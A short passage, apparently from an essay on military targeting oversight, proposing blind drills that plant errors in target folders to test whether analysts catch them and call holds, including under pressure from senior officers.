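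An outside team could test a targeting cell by planting errors in separate target folders, such as an old image date, a match with the no-strike list and coordinates for the wrong building. The exercise must run on a copy of the system with no link to a real weapon. Afterwards, the team should privately ask each person what they noticed. Suppose that in 20 drills somebody notices the error 16 times, calls a hold eight times and gets an answer from an independent source five times. Better training might help with the four errors nobody noticed. The eight cases where somebody noticed but didn't call a hold point to fear or custom, and the three holds that got no independent answer point to the officers who lift them.

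Frequent drills can make analysts seem better at catching errors than they are. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images for a target object missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in 100 did. Analysts who expect a planted error will also look harder than they do on an ordinary day. The team should therefore hide a few errors among many sound folders and avoid a regular schedule.

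The drills should also test the effect of rank. In a random half of them, a senior officer could press for the strike to go ahead. If analysts called a hold in nine of ten drills without that pressure and four of ten with it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction only about 3 percent of the time.
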